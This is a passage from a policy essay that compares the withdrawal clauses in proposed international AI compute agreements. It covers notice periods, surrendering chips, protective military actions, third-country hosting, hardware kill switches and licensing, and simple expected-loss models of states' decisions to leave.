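These comparisons make a compute agreement look more fragile than the NPT, at least between the leading powers. But they depend on the assumption that a state becomes safer by building what its rival is building. This is often plausible with nuclear weapons, because a state can deter an enemy with a bomb it never uses. If the builders of a superintelligence might lose control of it, however, a second project increases the risk of disaster, including for the state that starts it.

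Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state would lose 200 in a catastrophe and 10 from living under a rival's superior AI. One project has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and two racing projects have a 15 per cent chance. If the state stays out of the race, its expected loss is 0.10 × 200 + 0.90 × 10 = 29. If it follows, and has an even chance of winning the race when no catastrophe occurs, its expected loss is 0.15 × 200 + 0.85 × 5 = 34.25, so it should stay in the agreement.

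Now suppose its officials think the chance of catastrophe is only 1 per cent if the state stays and 1.5 per cent if it follows. The expected loss is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9 from staying and 0.015 × 200 + 0.985 × 5, or about 7.9, from following, so the state should follow. Its response to the same exit depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks the technology is.

Governments would probably sign a compute agreement only if they took the danger seriously, so the parties would at first be less inclined to follow another state out than the general record of rivalry suggests. Finke also expects states that believe more strongly in the risk to care less about preserving their sovereignty, which would make them more willing to accept intrusive inspections. Inspections would make it easier for the remaining parties to wait calmly after another state gives notice of withdrawal.

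This argument is weaker if an exit itself changes what other governments believe. If the first state to leave published research that seemed to show how to keep advanced AI under control, other governments might lower their estimates of the risk and leave for the same reason. They might also trust their own engineers more than a rival's. A state that thought the rival's project had a 10 per cent chance of disaster and its own only 2 per cent could decide that it had to finish first.

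The companies' behaviour so far supports this worry. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilization, yet he runs a company that builds it and has indicated that he does so because others would build it anyway. Governments, however, have more ways to stop a competitor than companies do, so they may have less need to join the race.

A government that believed in the danger could instead try to stop the state that left. Under the draft, parties would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go on to disrupt a project. The draft would concentrate chips in known places, partly to make them easier to disable. Strong belief in the danger could therefore prevent a chain of exits but make a military confrontation more likely, especially if the first state to leave had nuclear weapons.

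## Exit clauses proposed for a compute agreement

Two proposals for a compute agreement directly address withdrawal. Scher and colleagues want to stop a party from leaving to build superintelligence. Finke is more concerned with parties that feel trapped, either because a cap has outlived its purpose or because a state outside the agreement is catching up while they hold back.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
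|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| The leaver's AI chips | It must give them up or destroy them | No duty to give them up |
| After the exit | Sanctions and possibly force if it builds dangerous AI | No special penalty |

### A year's notice and no chips afterwards

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains a supreme-interests clause like those in older treaties. A party that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would coordinate inspections. Unlike the NPT, the article does not require the party to state its reasons or notify the Security Council, so other governments would have no official explanation to check.

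During those 12 months, the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must either send every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place the agreement's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues did not readily find anything this strict in older withdrawal clauses. France's 2004 proposal for the NPT was similar but covered only what a state had acquired from others.

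Scher and colleagues warn that if one country left their proposed agreement to race towards superintelligence, others might follow, so the agreement needs barriers to withdrawal. They are especially concerned about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member and then leaves. Under their draft, the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, and would consider how likely the buyer is to withdraw. The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no party accumulates enough to break out quickly.

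A state that obeyed Article XV would gain almost nothing by leaving, because it would have no large clusters left, while members could keep running existing AI models on their chips. A government that wanted more AI would therefore refuse to hand over its chips. Because the state would still be a party, refusing would breach the agreement and might entitle the others to suspend their own obligations without waiting out a year's notice. They would then fall less far behind the departing state, but the agreement could also unravel sooner.

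### What the draft's "protective actions" allow

A state that leaves the agreement and then works towards superintelligence would face pressure that could end in force. Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, any party could take what the draft calls protective actions, which include sabotaging AI projects by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military means.

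The draft allows a party to take protective action only if it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. The party must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the action to take territory or change a government, and it must stop once the threat has ended. The Executive Council reviews each action, but only afterwards.

However, fairly slight evidence could be enough to justify an action, because the draft presumes that any unauthorized AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. A training run just over the cap, similar in size to those that produced dozens of existing models, would trigger that presumption, although the proportionality requirement should rule out bombing a data centre in response.

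The legal basis is also doubtful. Parties promise not to treat a protective action as aggression, but that promise no longer binds a state that has left. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is hardly that. As a precedent for acting against a former party, Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. The Security Council imposed those sanctions, whereas the draft would let a single government decide to use force.

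### Five years, with the conditions to follow

Finke proposes a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, and the parties would then raise the cap in steps. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

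The idea comes from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. In 1985, governments agreed mainly to do research, and two years later they agreed on binding limits. Finke reverses the order because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. The limits would apply from the start, and the conditions for lifting them would come later.

A fixed term lets an unhappy party wait for the agreement to expire instead of withdrawing. If six months remained, a state that gave four months' notice would be free only two months early, and it would probably not risk its reputation for that. Expiry also releases everyone on the same day, so nobody falls behind by waiting. But Finke notes that developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing to race. Better algorithms would also have weakened the cap by then. If they kept improving at their past rate, a training run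 at the cap in year five would achieve as much as one about 240 times as large at the start.

Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outside state that used to be far behind has acquired enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The parties would need to leave the agreement in time to stay ahead, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. He notes that this period could be wrong if construction speeds up, or if the parties have a reliable way to see or stop the build-up.

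This reasoning applies to a threat from outside the agreement. It is little help in setting the notice period when the threat is another member, because a member that leaves already has its data centres.

If no outside state had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, Finke would leave out the exit clause. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, but that treaty had an exit clause, which Japan used as soon as it could, so it is at best a precedent for a long minimum term. Even without an exit clause, a determined government could argue that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, or claim to suspend it as Ukraine did with the landmine ban.

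Finke's appendix also gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. His four-month period would therefore be slightly longer than the NPT's, not shorter.

### A leading power gives notice

To compare the two clauses, suppose that both apply to an agreement with the inspections Scher and colleagues propose. States A and B, the two leading powers, each have 100,000 monitored H100s when A gives notice of withdrawal. Each wants to do a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which takes about five months on that many chips.

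In week 1, B knows a great deal under either clause. Inspectors are at A's declared sites, and A must update its register of chips at least every 90 days. A cannot lawfully move chips without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. If B raises a concern, A has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain.

B is less sure whether A has undeclared chips. The draft allows challenge inspections, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but each one requires consensus in the Executive Council, where A would have a seat. The draft does not remove a member's vote when it gives notice of withdrawal, so A could block every challenge inspection of its own territory and any finding that it had broken the rules. The obvious fix is to bar a departing member from voting on its own case.

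A could also expel the inspectors that week and start the large run at once, which would leave B about five months to respond.

By month 4, the clauses have very different effects. Under Finke's clause, A is no longer bound, the inspectors leave and A begins its large run. If B gave notice in week 1, it starts its own run a few days after A. If B negotiated for those four months and gives notice only in month 4, it is bound until month 8 and finishes its run in month 13, four months after A.

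Under Article XV, A still has eight months of its notice period left and should be getting rid of its chips. But the draft sets no timetable, so A can keep all 100,000 and promise to hand them over in month 11. If A instead had to give up an equal share each month, it would be down to about 67,000 chips by month 4, and the large run would take seven months instead of five. If A missed the first deadlines, B would know that A did not intend to comply and would have most of the year left to respond.

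Under Finke's clause, A has finished its large run by month 12 and may be three months into another. If B waited, it is still training its first model and has to rely on satellites and spies to learn what A is doing. Under Article XV, if A has complied, it has no large clusters left by then, and B has little reason to withdraw too. If A has refused, it still has 100,000 chips and can start the large run openly, unless B has already used sanctions or force to stop it.

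Even if A complied fully, nobody could be sure that it had declared everything. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be a small part of that remainder.

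The other parties would also have to keep refusing to sell new chips to A. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) think it would be difficult to make shared export controls that hold up if a country later decides to break them.

Twelve months is better for B than four if A must give up its chips on a timetable that inspectors can check. Without a timetable, A can stall while B stays bound.

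### Same-date exit and continued inspections

Giving B the right to leave on the same date as A would let B keep negotiating without falling behind, and would require no technology. A might refuse because it would lose its head start. Smaller parties might refuse too, since the two leading powers could then abandon the agreement together on a single notice.

A right for a second power (B) to withdraw on the same date as the first (A) would fit awkwardly with Article XV, which requires B to give up its chips too. If both gave up their chips, the world would have fewer AI chips than the agreement allows. But if A kept its chips, B would be very unlikely to surrender its own, so B's duty to disarm would have to depend on A's compliance.

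If inspections continued after state A left the agreement, state B would not have to plan for the worst case. For now, this would require foreign inspectors to stay beside A's chips. A would have strong reasons to refuse, particularly if it had left to train models it wanted to keep secret.

The remaining parties could still track new chips at the factory without A's consent. Production records would show what chips A had bought, but not how it was using them. The records would also be of limited use if A controlled much of the supply chain.

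### Chips in third countries

Scher and colleagues mention keeping important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. Companies already use distant data centres through the cloud, so this needs little new technology. But the infrastructure would need a lot of electricity, around 100 megawatts for 100,000 H100s.

If the arrangement worked, it would greatly lengthen a departing state's breakout time. The host could disconnect A's chips the day A gave notice, so B would have no new capability to fear. Withdrawal would then be more like leaving an international organization than leaving an arms-control treaty.

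A leading power would have to trust the host with its data and much of its economy. It might fear that the host would side with its rival or cut off its chips during an unrelated dispute. The host would also take a risk, since both powers would have reason to threaten it in a crisis. If the host left the agreement, it might keep both powers' chips.

### Chips that need several parties' consent

The parties could instead leave the chips where they are and share control over whether the chips run. Scher and colleagues suggest two versions. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Or chipmakers could build in locks that need regular approval from several parties, and the remaining parties would withhold approval from a state that left.

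*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such a licence as a cryptographic key, in effect a temporary password, that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip had done that much work, it would stop or slow down until the operator obtained another licence.

Each of these licences would have to allow very little computation. If each one allowed a month's work, A could do about 10²⁶ operations on its 100,000 chips after the others stopped renewing its licences, roughly 100 times the cap. Even a day's work would be 3.5 times the cap. But if each licence allowed only a few hours' work, an ordinary delay in issuing the next one could shut down services that people rely on.

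Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose chips that enforce the agreement's rules. A security processor sealed in with each AI chip would block forbidden work, such as training above the cap, and would accept new rules only if all or most parties had signed them cryptographically. If a government announced its withdrawal, its chips would still enforce the old rules. To escape them, it would have to manufacture new chips without the processor, which would give other parties time to react. Aarne and Petrie think this would help prevent a sudden collapse of the agreement.

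Shared control makes withdrawals less likely to spread by reducing the advantage of leaving first. Aarne and Petrie consider a state that values winning the AI race 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, and that has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it defects first. To simplify, let the present balance be worth 1 and let losing the race or suffering a catastrophe be worth 0. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 if there is no risk of catastrophe, so the state defects unless it thinks that risk is above about 11 per cent. If locked chips cut its chance of winning to 60 per cent, defecting is worth at most 0.9, and the state stays even if it sees no risk of catastrophe.

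Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. The technology for these is not ready, because a capable government could probably defeat the security of today's chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if two blocs distrust each other, each could supply its own security processor for every chip. The chip would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own part.

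A simpler idea is to make chips that can run models but not train them. Scher and Thiergart warn that people could probably adapt existing chips of this kind for training.

States would have good reasons to refuse shared control even if it worked. A rival could withhold licences over a trade dispute. A permanent kill switch could also be dangerous in a crisis, because each side might want to use its own before the other did. Aarne and Petrie also warn that if the rules on chips need joint approval, a state that secretly found a way around them could veto the update that would stop it, leaving every other state bound by the rules. They concede that this risk alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to many important states.

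### Temporary relief

A party under pressure to leave might stay if it could get an exception. For example, if an outside state were catching up, the members could allow one of them to do a single larger training run under inspection. That would remove its reason for leaving and keep the inspectors in place, so the other members would have less to fear than if it left.

The draft already includes two powers that the parties could adapt to help keep a state from leaving, though Scher and colleagues do not present either as a way to do this. The technical body may allow runs above the cap for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. Its director-general may also change the cap at once if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

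A temporary exception for a dangerous training run would need to limit total operations as well as time, because 100,000 chips could exceed the cap a hundredfold in 30 days. Inspectors would also have to check that the state did only the training it had requested. The exception's effects would not be fully temporary, since the state would keep the trained model. Rivals might refuse to grant the exception unless they received the same one or access to the model, and other parties would learn that threatening to leave can win concessions.

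### Whether harsh terms would keep states out

Severe penalties for leaving could discourage states from joining. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits are likely to change quickly. He adds that a party with too little freedom is more likely to violate the agreement. Article XV provides very little protection for a state that regrets joining, because the state would have to give up its chips to leave.

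The threat of force could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. A state that expects an attack after giving notice has reason to prepare in secret or to rush its AI training. The threat is also least credible against the states whose exit matters most. The United States and China could hardly bomb each other's data centres without risking nuclear war. A small country with few chips would be easier to attack, but its exit is less likely to lead others to leave.

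Scher and colleagues reply that similar agreements often leave the possible use of force unstated, but theirs states it because deterrence is central to the agreement. They argue that a government that knows the consequences is less likely to risk them, and that a written rule can restrict when and how others use force. They would allow military action only after diplomacy had failed, but want it available to deter leaders who wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them. They expect other countries to join once those countries understand the danger, and describe their deterrents as minimal compared with kill switches.

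The reply is reasonable about the value of clarity. A frightened nuclear power might attack a rival's data centres whether or not a treaty mentioned it, and rules agreed in advance could make a misunderstanding less likely. But the reply holds only if the parties still agree about the danger, and a state may leave because it no longer agrees. Such a state would see a strike on its data centres as an attack on its economy and would probably retaliate.

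The best argument for developing shared control over chips is that it could stop a departing state without an attack. Until it exists, monthly deadlines for handing over chips would be an easy improvement to Article XV. Other governments would find out within weeks whether the departing state was complying, while they still had time to negotiate or impose sanctions.
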